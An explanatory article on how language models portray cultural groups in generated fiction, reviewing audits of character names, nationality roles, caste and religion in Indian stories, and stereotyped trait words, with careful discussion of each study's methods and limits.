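# Cultural representation and stereotyping in stories and scripts written by language models

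## What do people ask language models to write, and what counts as harm in a portrayal?

Developers train large language models on very large amounts of text so that the models can continue or answer a piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People use them to write letters, computer code and fiction. A bedtime story needs a child with a name and a home, and a screenplay may need a doctor, a landlord or a grandmother. These characters belong to social groups even when the text doesn't mention them, so a system that writes stories for many readers also produces many portrayals of women, immigrants, Nigerians or Muslims. Researchers who study cultural representation in such text look at who appears, what the characters are like, what happens to them, and whether people from the group would recognise the portrayal.

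### What people ask for

Much of the public evidence on how people use language models comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations from the Allen Institute for AI, which offered free access to ChatGPT's models to anyone who agreed to let researchers publish the logs. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) classified 573,453 of its English-language conversations, held between April 2023 and May 2024 with GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4, and found that 34 percent included a request for fiction. About half of that fiction was fanfiction, and about a quarter was sexually explicit. The 34 percent counts conversations, and a small group of heavy users held most of them. Two percent of the fiction users accounted for more than 80 percent of the fiction conversations, and when the researchers kept only one conversation per user, the share fell to 7.1 percent. The site required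 no login and was hosted on a platform for machine-learning enthusiasts, so its visitors were hardly typical.

In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) studied a newer, larger release of the same logs and found a similar order of magnitude. They counted 275,635 story prompts, or 10.8 percent of the English prompts of at least 20 words. When they checked 100 prompts by hand, roughly a fifth of those the automatic classifier had flagged were not story requests, so the true share is probably a little lower. Most users wanted ordinary prose. Others wanted scripts, voiceover narration, or roleplay, in which the model speaks as one character and the user as another.

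*Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities* (Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 audit in which creative writing made up 21 percent of interactions, the largest category at the time. That figure is best treated as historical, because the user base has since grown and changed. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than a billion people use ChatGPT and lists writing among the leading uses. If one in a hundred of them ever asked for a story, that would be at least ten million people. Many would not ask in English, the only language both WildChat studies cover, since more than half of active users mainly used another language by June 2026, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

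Anthropic (2026), which makes Claude, classified more than 80 percent of the conversations that produced creative writing as personal, most often fanfiction, worldbuilding and poetry. Another 13 percent were for work, mostly short video scripts, screenwriting and speeches. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found in data from mid-2025 that roleplay is unusually popular among users of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hundreds of models. The researchers work for OpenRouter and an investment firm. Their "roleplay" category includes adult content and games as well as creative dialogue, so it is a loose guide to storytelling.

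Some companies sell stories as a product. Google's Gemini Storybook makes ten-page illustrated books from a prompt. Google markets it to both adults and children, and a parent can request a story built around a particular child. Gupta and colleagues report that Character.AI, where users create fictional characters and talk with them, has more than 20 million users a month, over half of them born since the late 1990s.

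People also use language models to play interviewees, and the invented person can stand in for a real one in an official setting. In March 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) announced three AI pilots, including one to improve the training of immigration officers (the law firm Akin Gump, *DHS Unveils Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*). New officers have to practise interviews of about three hours with people seeking refugee status, and experienced colleagues used to leave their normal duties to play the refugee. In the pilot, the trainee typed questions and a model answered as the applicant. An official named Boyce said the agency welcomed the model's less predictable replies (Washington Technology, *DHS generative AI pilot embraces hiccups of emerging tech*, 2024). Alejandro Mayorkas, then head of the department, told reporters that real applicants are slow to talk about their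 trauma, and "we're teaching the machine to be reticent as well" (iTnews Asia, *US explores AI to train immigration officers on talking to refugees*). DHS announced in October 2024 that it had completed the pilot successfully.

There is a fair case for the exercise, since it gives trainees more practice without requiring anyone to relive fleeing their home. Nguyen and colleagues object that generated refugees may misrepresent the lives of real ones and strengthen ideas about which immigrants are "worthy". They tested commercial models with short story prompts, not the DHS system, so their objection is only a reason to examine such a system before relying on it.

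### How a prompt becomes a story

Programs that write stories are older than language models. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) dates one of them, SAGA II, to 1960. It assembled short Western plays by choosing at random among branches that its makers had prepared, so all of the content came from human authors.

A language model has no such stock of branches. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next, draws one, adds it to the text, and repeats the step with the longer text. The probability of a whole story is the product of all these steps:

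P(story | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × P(w₃ | prompt, w₁, w₂) × …

The prompt "Write a story about a doctor" doesn't name the doctor, but the story will probably need a name within a line or two, so the model samples one from its probabilities. Every later word then depends on that name. A doctor called Amina might make a different hospital, family and set of troubles more likely than a doctor called Emily would. The model chooses the setting, the patient's job and what counts as a happy ending in the same way. Translation leaves far less open because the original text largely determines the output.

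The probabilities come from two stages of training, both shaped by people. In pretraining, the model learns from a broad body of text. In post-training, developers adjust it using examples and human or machine judgments of which answers are better. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note that developers define "quality" text when they filter the data, and that annotators rank answers, often by standards a manager or client has set. Liu and colleagues found that published research on story writing relies almost entirely on prompting models rather than training them for the task. Companies may do more of this training in private, but it is reasonable to suppose that many of a model's storytelling habits are by-products of training for other things.

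The median story prompt in Deshmukh and colleagues' data was 114 words long, so users may leave less to the model than a prompt like "a story about a doctor" would. Some users set a character's culture and then change it. The researchers counted about 1,500 such edits among some 166,000. These edits were among those least associated with a change in the story's overall arc, though the automatic labelling of arcs is unreliable and the researchers call the result suggestive. In fanfiction, the source work has already established who the characters are.

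All this limits what one can conclude from tests with short prompts, but the median is itself limited because Deshmukh and colleagues dropped every prompt under 20 words. Their cutoff would have excluded a typical 19-word prompt from the study by Nguyen and colleagues, about an American doctor on an overtime shift in intensive care. Length is also a poor measure of what a prompt specifies, since a user can write a hundred words about a murder plot without saying where the detective's parents came from.

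### Harm in a portrayal

Discussions of harm usually start by distinguishing allocative from representational harm. An allocative harm denies somebody a job, a loan or a service. A representational harm lies in how a group is portrayed, even if nobody suffers a material loss. Nguyen and colleagues use the term for harms that reproduce unjust social hierarchies along lines of identity. This definition includes a moral judgment that some hierarchies are unjust, and it does not require proof that a reader was left worse off. Somebody who thinks a portrayal is harmful only if it changes what people believe or do will want more evidence before calling it harmful. The two kinds of harm can also overlap, as when an officer who has practised on caricatures of refugees later decides real cases.

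Nguyen and colleagues take their categories from a taxonomy that Shelby and co-authors published in 2023. It has five broad classes of harm from algorithmic systems: representational, allocative, quality-of-service (the system works worse for some people), interpersonal and societal. The representational class has six kinds, which look different from one another in stories. The examples that follow are invented.

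Demeaning a group means presenting it as lower in worth or standing, as when the only Roma family in a village tale are thieves and the narrator treats this as natural. Alienating a group means leaving out an identity that matters to the events, as when a story about a civil-rights march never mentions that the marchers are Black. Denying people the chance to self-identify means giving them a label they have not chosen, for example when a user describes herself as Kurdish and the story makes her heroine Turkish. A careful reader can identify each of these harms in a single text.

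The remaining three are harder to catch that way. Stereotyping assigns a trait to every member of a group because they belong to it, which is a fault even if the trait is flattering or common in the group. One Korean character who is brilliant at mathematics is not a stereotype by itself. Reifying a category means treating a social grouping as a fixed fact of nature, so that "the African" or "the Oriental" has one temperament and one kind of life. A single story can do this openly, but it more often comes from many stories that all portray the group the same way. Erasing a group means leaving it out, but no short story has room for every group.

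Markedness is a related but subtler pattern. A story might say "The surgeon drove home to her daughter" or "The Nigerian surgeon drove home to her daughter." Neither sentence is insulting. But if the first surgeon is American, and the writer regularly labels every nationality except American, readers learn to see American surgeons as the norm and others as a special kind of surgeon. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which models often marked cultures of the Global Majority (roughly, the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania) in this way, with language that made them seem foreign or exotic.

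### One story and a thousand

In another invented case, a user asks for a story about a nurse who helps a new colleague through a first night shift. The model writes a story in which Emily steadies Priya, who is nervous and forgets to check a drip. There is nothing wrong with this story, since new nurses are often nervous and Priya is a realistic name for one.

Suppose a researcher sends the same prompt a thousand times, and exactly one of the two nurses has an Indian name in 100 of the stories. In 95 of those 100 she is the newcomer who needs help, and in five she gives it. If the model assigned the roles at random, she would be the newcomer in about 50, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 95 to 5 would be far below one in a billion. Each of the 95 stories is as unobjectionable as the first, so the objection is to the process that produced them, which can only be seen by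 examining many stories together.

This is why researchers study distributions and use such large samples. The standard error of a share *p* estimated from *n* independent stories is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a group that appears in a tenth of stories, a sample of ten gives an error of about nine percentage points, which is too imprecise to be useful. A sample of a thousand reduces the error to about one point. Nguyen and colleagues used half a million stories that one of them, Evan Shieh, had collected with co-authors for an earlier study. Five models, all released in 2023 or earlier, each wrote a thousand stories for each of two versions of 50 scenarios.

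Parents can easily miss such a pattern. Researchers at the University of Washington gave six models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Olmo 3 and Mistral Medium) the opening of a children's story in which an animal sets off for a place such as a river or a farm. UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) reports that across 23,800 replies, 57 percent of the animals were neutral or had no gender, 41 percent were male and 2 percent were female. A parent who gets one story about a male bear has no cause for complaint. At a rate of 2 percent, even a parent who read fifty of these stories would have a better than one-in-three chance of meeting no female animal, and would probably put it down to luck.

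Judging a distribution still requires a baseline. Melanie Walsh, the senior author, had earlier examined 300 popular children's books, in which most of the common kinds of animal were usually male. She had also asked 1,300 people to complete similar stories, and in those every kind of animal was more likely to be male. A model could be expected to match the books, match what people write, or split the characters evenly. For human characters, researchers often use census shares. Each baseline reflects a view of what fiction is for, and a model can look fair against one and badly skewed against another.

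Stories by language models warrant large-scale audits more than stories by novelists do, because a handful of models now write for an enormous public. Novelists have habits too, but readers encounter them alongside the habits of other novelists. A model's habit recurs in stories written for many different readers, who don't compare them and so may not notice it.

### Stand-ins for culture

To count portrayals of cultures in half a million stories, researchers need signs of culture that software can find. They usually use nationality words, personal names and census categories, which are all rough indicators.

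Nationality words are the easiest to search for, but a search can misidentify a character's nationality. Nguyen and colleagues first tried word-matching, which assigned the second character any nationality in the story other than the one in the prompt. Only 59 percent of those labels were right. Its errors included mentions of Mexican food, plural identities such as Vietnamese-American, and the name Michael Jordan, which it matched to the country Jordan. A model they trained for the task reached 98 percent on the same hand-labelled examples.

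Better software doesn't solve the deeper problem that countries don't correspond to cultures. India has hundreds of languages and deep divisions of caste and religion, so a story that is true to a Brahmin household in Chennai can be foreign to a Dalit one in the same city. Kurdish culture spans several countries. Groups of countries are even cruder categories. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, define the Global Majority in their comparison as the 135 members of the Group of 77, a bloc at the United Nations that includes Singapore and Qatar but not Mexico.

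Names suggest a background without establishing it. A Maria Santos may be Filipina, Brazilian or American, and many Black Americans have names that a classifier would label white. Census categories reflect the country that created them. "Asian" on an American form covers both a Hmong farmer's daughter and a banker from Tokyo, and the category means something different in Britain. Even a perfect label would be little help in judging whether the portrayal is accurate, and people from the same town may disagree about that.

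Markedness makes the counting harder. A search for nationality words will find the Vietnamese patient but miss the American nurse beside her, because the story never calls the nurse American. Researchers can look for other clues, such as the nurse's name or the city where she works, or they can assume that an unlabelled character belongs to the majority, though this means adopting the convention they set out to measure.

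## Who appears in a story when the prompt leaves identity open?

The half-million stories that Nguyen and colleagues searched for nationalities come from an earlier audit of the names and pronouns that models choose when a prompt doesn't mention race or gender. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) collected the stories for *Laissez-Faire Harms* between August and November 2023 from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. Nguyen and colleagues cite the journal version, *Intersectional biases in narratives produced by open-ended prompting of generative language models*, which appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2026 and uses the same 2023 stories.

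The 50 scenarios cover fifteen school subjects ("learning"), fifteen occupations ("labor") and twenty situations between partners, friends or siblings ("love"). Each scenario has two prompts, which Shieh and colleagues call power-neutral and power-laden. In one learning scenario, the power-neutral prompt asks for "an American student who excels in science class", and the power-laden prompt asks for "an American star student who mentors a struggling student in science class". In a labor scenario, the power-neutral prompt describes a doctor on an overtime shift, and the power-laden prompt describes a doctor treating a patient. In a love scenario, the first describes two partners on a date, and the second describes one partner who pays the bill for the other.

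Some of these prompts are only loosely neutral. Only the love scenarios have two characters of equal standing. The neutral school and work prompts have a single character, who is usually doing well, so a group missing from those stories is missing from a set of mostly successful characters.

### From names to shares

Shieh and colleagues inferred race from first names. For each name they looked up how its bearers describe themselves in Florida's voter records, which cover 27 million people:

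likelihood of a race, given a name = voters with that name and race / all voters with that name

About 72 percent of Marias in the records are Latina, so every Maria in a story adds 0.72 to the count of Latino characters and 0.28 to other groups. The average over all named characters gives each group's share. The team inferred gender from pronouns, titles and words such as "brother", and counted singular "they" as non-binary. They trained a version of GPT-3.5 to extract the names and gendered words from the stories, and it was right about 98 percent of the time when it reported one.

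They then measured omission with a representation ratio:

representation ratio = group's share of characters / group's share of a comparison population

A group's ratio is its share of characters divided by its share of the population, which for most groups comes from the US census. A ratio of 0.5 means the group appears half as often as its population share would suggest. In the neutral stories, White characters made up between 71 percent (ChatGPT 3.5, school) and 84 percent (PaLM 2, relationships) of the cast, compared with about 59 percent of the US population. No other racial group exceeded 13.2 percent in any model or domain. The median ratio for White characters was 1.25 in school stories and 1.34 in work stories, and every other racial group had a median below 1. Women had a ratio of 1.07 and non-binary characters 0.10. More than 97 percent of couples were a man and a woman.

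The lowest racial ratio, 0.22 for Middle Eastern and North African characters in work stories, is also one of the least reliable. The census had no such category, so the researchers used the group's share of living people with Wikipedia biographies, about 3.8 percent. Those people come from all over the world, so the ratio doesn't compare the stories with the American population.

Counting each name as a fraction of several racial groups can also make a cast look more mixed than it would to any reader. If a model named every character Sarah or John, in equal numbers, the method would still count about 14 percent of them as not White, because some people with those names aren't. In the neutral stories, Sarah appears 33,943 times, John 33,111 times, Maria 1,575 times, Juan 16 times and Priya once, while Ahmed does not appear at all.

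Pacific Islanders are the clearest example of how the ratio can mislead. The models produced almost no names with more than a 24 percent likelihood of belonging to the group, and a search of all 500,000 stories for people described as "Native Hawaiian", "Pacific Islander" or "Samoan" found none. Their median ratio in work stories was still 0.66, which suggests only moderate underrepresentation, because the ratio adds up small fractions of names that more likely belong to other groups. Counting fractions does give some weight to Black characters whom a method that assigns each name to a single group would label White.

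### Who gets the weaker role

Minority names become much more common when the prompt adds somebody who needs help. The subordination ratio compares a group's share of the two roles:

subordination ratio = group's share of weaker characters / group's share of stronger characters

A ratio above 1 means the group appears more often as the struggling student, the patient or the friend who can't pay than as the mentor, the doctor or the friend with money. A ratio below 1 means the reverse. The ratio doesn't depend on census data, because both shares come from the same stories.

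The audit's most striking example concerns a single name. In an extended abstract from 2025, Shieh and colleagues report that Claude made "Juan" a struggling student 1,380 times and a star student once. Claude wrote 50,000 stories with unequal roles, so taking one stronger and one weaker character per story, the sum is:

(1,380 / 50,000) / (1 / 50,000) = 1,380

The preprint's table of names shows that both counts cover all three domains, so some of these Juans were patients, employees or friends rather than students. The ratio of 1,380 is also imprecise because it depends on a single story in which Juan had the stronger role. With five such stories, it would have been 276. It is still safe to conclude that Claude 2.0 hardly ever gave Juan the stronger role.

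In the school stories from all five models combined, Juan is the struggling student 2,213 times and the star 12 times, a ratio of 184 to 1. Maria is the struggling student 13,580 times and the star 364 times. She is the struggling student in 18 percent of the 75,000 stories that have one, but she appears in fewer than 1 percent of the neutral school stories. Sarah and John are more often the star. There are exceptions, such as Amari, a mostly Black name that PaLM 2 gave to 1,251 star students and almost no struggling ones.

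The ratios for whole groups are far smaller. *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases in Narratives*, a revised manuscript of the audit, reports medians across the five models. Asian women have a median ratio of 3.75 in work stories but 0.45 in school stories, where they are more often the star. The median is 0.25 for White women in school stories and 0.69 for White men in work stories. The group ratios are smaller partly because much of each group's count comes from fractions of common names like Emily, which the models use in both roles.

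To get around this, Shieh and colleagues kept only names above a given racial likelihood, computed the ratio, repeated this for every threshold from 1 to 100 percent, and took the median. By this measure, Asian, Black, Latino and Middle Eastern characters were subordinate in 104 of 120 combinations of model, domain, race and gender, while White characters were subordinate in one of 30. The paper's phrase "thousands of times more likely" applies to the most extreme of these results. The thresholded ratios show how the models treat characters with recognisably Latino or Arab names, but they exaggerate how differently the models treat each group as a whole.

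In every unequal prompt, though, the stronger character comes first and is "American", while the weaker one comes second and has no stated nationality, so the effect of role can't be separated from the effects of order and label. Perhaps a model gives the first character its usual name and then picks a contrasting one for the second, without associating Juan with failure in particular.

Character order alone can't explain the results, because the neutral love stories also have a second character, yet Juan appears only four times in those 100,000 stories. In the 100,000 unequal love stories, he has the weaker role 965 times and the stronger role 115 times. But the neutral prompts ask for two *American* partners, friends or siblings, so the word "American" could explain part of the difference.

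### Is it the word "American"?

In the first of two studies on this question, Nguyen and colleagues searched the same half-million stories for characters with a stated nationality other than American. Among the stories with unequal roles, 9,050 had such a character. The weaker character had the non-American nationality in 8,919 of these stories and the stronger one in 145, a ratio of 61.5 to 1. Both counts include 14 stories in which both characters did.

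Much of this ratio came from the prompts, which had already made the stronger character American, so she could be Italian-American but hardly just Italian. The same applies to the neutral stories. Only 210 of the 250,000, less than 0.1 percent, had a character with a foreign nationality. Nguyen and colleagues compare the 14.3 percent of US residents who were born abroad with a figure of 1.8 percent, which is the share among neutral stories that mention a foreign country. Neither share is comparable with the census figure, because a story of a hundred words rarely includes anyone's birthplace.

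The more informative result is how the models distributed nationalities among the roles. The word "American" can't explain why a Guatemalan should be a patient and an Indian a new employee. The researchers worked out how often each country's characters filled each of 150 possible roles, grouped countries with similar patterns, and measured the variety within each group by its entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

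Here pᵢ is the share of characters in role i. If the entropy is H bits, the characters' roles are as varied as 2^H equally common roles, so the maximum of 7.23 bits occurs when all 150 roles are equally common.

Characters from India, Pakistan, Russia and Ukraine have the narrowest range of roles, at 2.75 bits, or about seven roles. In 59 percent of cases, they are new employees mentored by an American software developer. Characters from a second group of countries, which includes Guatemala, Haiti, Kenya, Nigeria and Syria, are mostly patients of an American doctor. Those from Afghanistan, Iraq, the Philippines and Vietnam are most often a nurse's patients. Characters from another group, made up of France, Italy, Japan, Brazil, the United Kingdom and nine other countries, have a wider range of roles, at 4.27 bits, or about 19 roles, and are mostly friends and partners.

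Not all of these results fit a simple contrast between rich and poor countries. The most varied group, at 4.66 bits, includes Mexico, China, Ecuador and Venezuela, and France is the second most common nationality among subordinate characters, after Mexico. A French woman whose friend teaches her poker and a Guatemalan girl with a failing heart both count as subordinate, so the count has to be read alongside the content of the stories.

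For the second study, Nguyen and colleagues rewrote the 50 unequal prompts so that the stronger character came from each of 195 countries in turn, as in "a star student from Iran". GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025, wrote 30 stories for each prompt and country, 292,500 in all. If models simply favour whichever country the user names, prompts about Iranian mentors should produce foreign mentees about as often as prompts about American mentors.

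Only 172 stories included a character of a different nationality from the person the story was about. Of these, 21 came from the 1,500 stories about people from the United States, and the Netherlands was next with six. The American rate was 1.4 percent, about 27 times the average for the other 194 countries. Even with so few cases, a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The study gives good evidence that this model put foreigners in the weaker role more readily when the stronger character was American.

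The 172 stories support few other conclusions. The other countries produced 151 of them, fewer than one each on average, which is too few to show which nationalities Iranian or Brazilian mentors tend to help. All 172 foreign characters had the weaker role, but the prompts had already given the stronger one a nationality. The stories also don't show why the United States is different. Models may treat Americans as natural helpers of foreigners, or their training data may contain more about immigrants in America than about immigrants elsewhere. Countries with many immigrants, such as Canada and Qatar, would make a useful comparison if there were enough stories.

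GPT-4.1 Nano produced foreign characters in the weaker role less than half as often as the older models did, in 1.4 percent of stories with unequal roles compared with about 3.6 percent. Nguyen and colleagues also argue that the change of model made little difference, but they calculate the older rate as 1.8 percent by dividing 8,919 by all 500,000 stories, half of which came from neutral prompts. The drop could be due to the model or to the change from "American" to "from the United States". The comparison between countries is unaffected, because it uses one model throughout.

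The search also missed characters whose origin is only implied, such as a student "from Cairo". Nguyen and colleagues therefore also compared the wording of the stories. They found that phrases like "mango tree" were distinctive of Global Majority countries, while phrases like "final exam" were distinctive of the others. So a prompt that puts an Iranian or a Kenyan in the stronger role can remove the American rescuer but still produce a narrow picture of the country.

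### Majorities within India

Both audits use an American norm as their baseline. Most readers in India would first notice other divisions, such as religion and caste (the hereditary ranking of social groups). For *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), Seth, Choudhary and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. They chose these events because the ceremonies usually reveal a family's religion and often its caste.

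India's government recognises three categories of disadvantaged groups: Scheduled Castes (which include Dalits), Scheduled Tribes, and Other Backward Classes. Everyone else belongs to the "General" castes, which have historically been dominant. Half of the prompts asked the model to mention the main characters' caste where relevant, without saying which caste. The other half didn't mention caste, and the researchers used the resulting stories to study religion. They read and coded all the stories by hand.

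For each state and event, the researchers sent the model a plain prompt 100 times, each time with no memory of its earlier answers. They also ran two versions in which they showed the model its previous stories and asked for "another" or "a different" one. The table gives the percentage of birth stories that featured General castes, next to those castes' share of the state's population.

| State | Population | Plain prompt | "Another story" | "A different story" |
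|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajasthan | 27 | 70 | 16 | 27 |
| Odisha | 15 | 50 | 11 | 27 |
| Tamil Nadu | 5 | 52 | 12 | 27 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 20 | 76 | 73 | 65 |

With the plain prompt, General castes were heavily overrepresented in stories about births, weddings and deaths in every state. In Tamil Nadu, they appeared in birth stories at ten times their population share. Asking for variety had inconsistent effects. Requesting "another story" took General castes well below their population share in Rajasthan but changed almost nothing in Uttar Pradesh.

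Religion was harder to shift. Muslims are about 19 percent of the population of Uttar Pradesh, but only one in a hundred of the plain birth stories there was about a Muslim family. Asking for another story raised this to 5 percent, and asking for a different one brought it down to zero. The wedding results are starker still: across four states and three kinds of prompt, 1,200 stories in all, the researchers report no Muslim share above zero. (They left out stories whose religion was unclear, about 8 percent of the total.)

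The requests for variety are weaker evidence than the plain prompts. Each new story followed a list of the earlier ones, so a hundred stories in a row are closer to one long run than to a hundred independent tests, and the significance tests don't account for this. In the stories about death in Odisha, for example, Hindu rites fell from 83 percent with the plain prompt to 46 percent with "another" and 3 percent with "a different". Most of the replacements were ceremonies that the stories called "tribal", often without naming a tribe. The model may have produced one alternative and then kept repeating it, and a second run might have produced a different one.

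Odisha's stories also had the highest share of invented castes. The researchers could find no record of 18 percent of the caste names in them, compared with 2 to 5 percent in the other states' stories. A count of groups would include these invented castes and so overstate the stories' diversity.

Seth and colleagues suggest a "winner-takes-all" mechanism, in which the model turns a modest majority in its training data into near-total dominance in its output. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that four in five relevant texts are about Hindu families, which gives odds of 4 to 1. If training cubed those odds to 64 to 1, over 98 percent of the model's stories would be about Hindus. Adding more texts about Muslim families could therefore leave the output nearly unchanged.

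The researchers couldn't inspect GPT-4 Turbo's training data, so they can't tell whether its stories reflect sharpening or a lack of suitable texts. They point out that there is plenty of writing about Indian Muslims. There may be much less that describes a Muslim birth in Rajasthan as a "ritual", and that wording could have steered the model towards Hindu ceremonies.

Their results for marriage reveal a different limit of counting. Marriages between the broad caste categories are rare in India, at between 2 and 14 percent in the four states, yet they were much more common in the stories. Seth and colleagues propose that the model picks the bride's caste and the groom's caste separately. Leaving out Scheduled Tribes, as they do, the chance of a mixed couple would then be:

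Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of each caste category. For Rajasthan's population this gives 63 percent, against a real rate of 2 percent. The stories written after requests for variety came close to this prediction in most states. A model could therefore match the census perfectly for individual characters and still describe a society in which caste hardly affects whom people marry. Some readers might welcome that as an ideal, but it would be a poor description of Rajasthan.

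### How far the results reach

The omission figures depend on which population the stories are compared with. White pupils are about 45 percent of enrolment in American public schools, well below the White share of the whole population. The lowest White share in any model's neutral school stories, 71 percent, is 1.2 times the census share and nearly 1.6 times the enrolment share. The difference can be even larger for occupations. About 36 percent of American software developers are Asian, compared with 6 percent of the population, so the expected share of Asian characters in stories about developers varies widely with the comparison used. Shieh and colleagues chose the census as a minimum standard, and whether fiction should match it at all is a separate question. The subordination results don't depend on the comparison population.

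Inferring race from names is a bigger weakness. The prompts were designed to produce roughly 850,000 characters, but only 612,181 had names, so more than a quarter of the cast has no race in the data, including any unnamed patient or customer. Names like Hiroshi and Ahmed may also suggest a recent immigrant as much as a racial group. A Japanese-American whose family has lived in California for a century might well be called Emily. The gap between Juan and John therefore probably reflects both race and foreignness, and the nationality results suggest that foreignness is an important part of it.

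These models are also old. The newest of the seven is GPT-4.1 Nano, and no one seems to have published a repeat of either the American or the Indian audit on the leading models of 2026. Five models from four companies showed the same pattern in 2023, so it is unlikely to be one developer's fault, and later models trained on similar text may well show it too. But developers have changed their training a great deal since then, and the lower rate in GPT-4.1 Nano is a reason not to assume that the old ratios still hold.

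The University of Washington's test of animal stories, which included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, is the closest thing to an update of the 2023 audit. Female animals were almost absent from those stories, whereas women were slightly overrepresented in the audit. The two tests used different models and prompts, so they can't show whether the treatment of women got worse. They do show that a model's treatment of human characters doesn't reliably predict its treatment of animal characters. Researchers also couldn't simply rerun the old method on new stories, because recent models often use names like Elara, which hardly any voters have, so voter records would be of little help.

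## Which traits do models give a character whose group is named?

Users often specify a character's identity, for example by asking for a story about a Nigerian student or a Persian girl. The model then supplies the character's other traits. Researchers study these traits by naming different groups in prompts to the same model and comparing the text it writes.

### Flattering stereotypes

Much of this research builds on a method that Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) introduced in *Marked Personas*. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to portray imaginary people, with prompts like "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." Five racial or ethnic groups and three genders made 15 combinations, and each model wrote 90 portraits of each, 2,700 in total. The researchers treated White and male as the unmarked identities and measured how strongly each word set another group apart:

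difference = log(odds of the word in the group's portraits) − log(odds of the word in the unmarked portraits)

They adjusted for each word's overall frequency, so that a rare word wouldn't rank highly by chance, and divided the difference by its standard error. A word counted if the result exceeded 1.96, the usual cutoff for statistical significance. A word counted as typical of Asian women only if it passed this test twice, once against the portraits of White people and once against those of men.

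The distinctive words in portraits of White people mostly describe colouring, such as "blue", "blonde" and "freckles". For Asian women they include "petite" and "delicate", for Latina women "vibrant" and "curvaceous", for Black women "strength" and "resilience", and for Middle Eastern people "headscarf" and "religious". "Culture" and "heritage" are typical of portraits of several groups, but not of White people. None of the leading words is negative, so a filter for insults would not remove any of them.

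Kambhatla and co-authors had earlier asked Black and White Americans to describe themselves, or to imagine being of the other race. Cheng and colleagues searched these portraits and the models' portraits for words from published lists of stereotypes about the two groups, and found more of them in the models'. The models used only the kinder words, such as "tall" and "athletic", and never "lazy" or "violent", which are also listed. GPT-3.5 also used more of the "Black" words in its White portraits than in its Black ones, because it made White men tall and athletic too. Such word lists are therefore a poor measure by themselves.

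Cheng and colleagues argue that praising somebody as resilient makes the hardship they endure seem normal, and they cite research linking the ideal of the "strong Black woman" to psychological distress. That research concerns women who live with the expectation, not people who read generated text, so it supports the argument only indirectly.

In GPT-3.5's portraits, "independent" stood out only for women and "powerful" only for Black people. Calling women independent but never saying it of men implies that independence is unexpected in a woman. The researchers suspect that OpenAI's efforts to reduce bias caused this pattern, but the company hadn't published enough for them to check.

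The prompts push the models towards such language, since a model told only to be an Asian woman has little else to describe. But the prompts about White men had the same form. The pattern also appeared when the researchers asked for 30 stories about each of the 15 groups, even though a plot gives the model more to write about. Apart from explicit labels, the only words typical of the unmarked groups were neutral ones like "town" and "shop". "Martial arts" was typical of stories about Asians, and "determined" and "worked hard" were typical of stories about women of colour.

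In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 1,512 portraits by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 with human-written portraits. The models' portraits also emphasised racial markers and used more culturally coded language than the human ones, in elaborate sentences with little information about the person. The researchers call favourable stereotypes "benevolent bias". The models date from 2024, so the study extends the evidence for this pattern by only about a year.

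Participants in a survey for *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) compared ten generated portraits with ten by specialists in human-computer interaction who had little practice writing them. The participants found the generated portraits clearer, more consistent and more informative, but also more positive and more stereotypical.

### One trait fixed, eighteen left open

Cheng and colleagues had to decide in advance which identities were unmarked, and they studied only race and gender. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) avoided both limits. It described characters by 19 attributes, including age, religion, education, income and housing, with 79 possible values in total. Each prompt specified one value, such as Buddhist or retired, and one of 36 situations, such as a family dinner or a car accident. The model generated all other details. Native speakers translated the 2,844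 prompts so that the study covered ten languages. The 23 models tested, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote about 650,000 stories of roughly 200 words each.

Three smaller models then read each story and recorded the main character's attributes, entering "unknown" where the text gave no evidence. The researchers checked 30 stories by hand and found that the recorded values contradicted their own about 5 percent of the time. To find out which traits went together, they tested for statistical significance and calculated the lift:

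lift(a, b) = P(b | a) / P(b)

Here *a* is the value in the prompt, *b* is a value the model chose, and P(b | a) is the share of characters with *a* who also have *b*. The researchers kept a link only if its lift was at least 2, meaning that *b* was at least twice as common among characters with *a* as it was overall.

Suppose a model writes 100 stories about characters from each of six religions, and 60 of the 600 characters are farmers, so P(farmer) is 0.10. If 25 of the 100 Hindu characters are farmers, P(farmer | Hindu) is 0.25 and the lift is 2.5, which is high enough for the researchers to keep the link. If only 15 are farmers, the lift is 1.5, and the researchers would drop the link even if it were statistically significant. Even in the first case, three-quarters of the Hindu characters are not farmers.

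Lift cannot exceed 1/P(b). If most of a model's characters live in cities, no group can reach a lift of 2 for city life, so the method misses traits that are common in every group. Similarly, when an attribute has only two values, such as parent and childless, and the characters are split evenly between them, parents can reach a lift of 2 for a trait only if no childless character has it. Yet the published list has 22 models linking parenthood with being aged 30 to 44, and it seems unlikely that those models never wrote a childless character of that age. Some of the listed links probably fall short of the threshold, so "at least twice as common" is best read as approximate.

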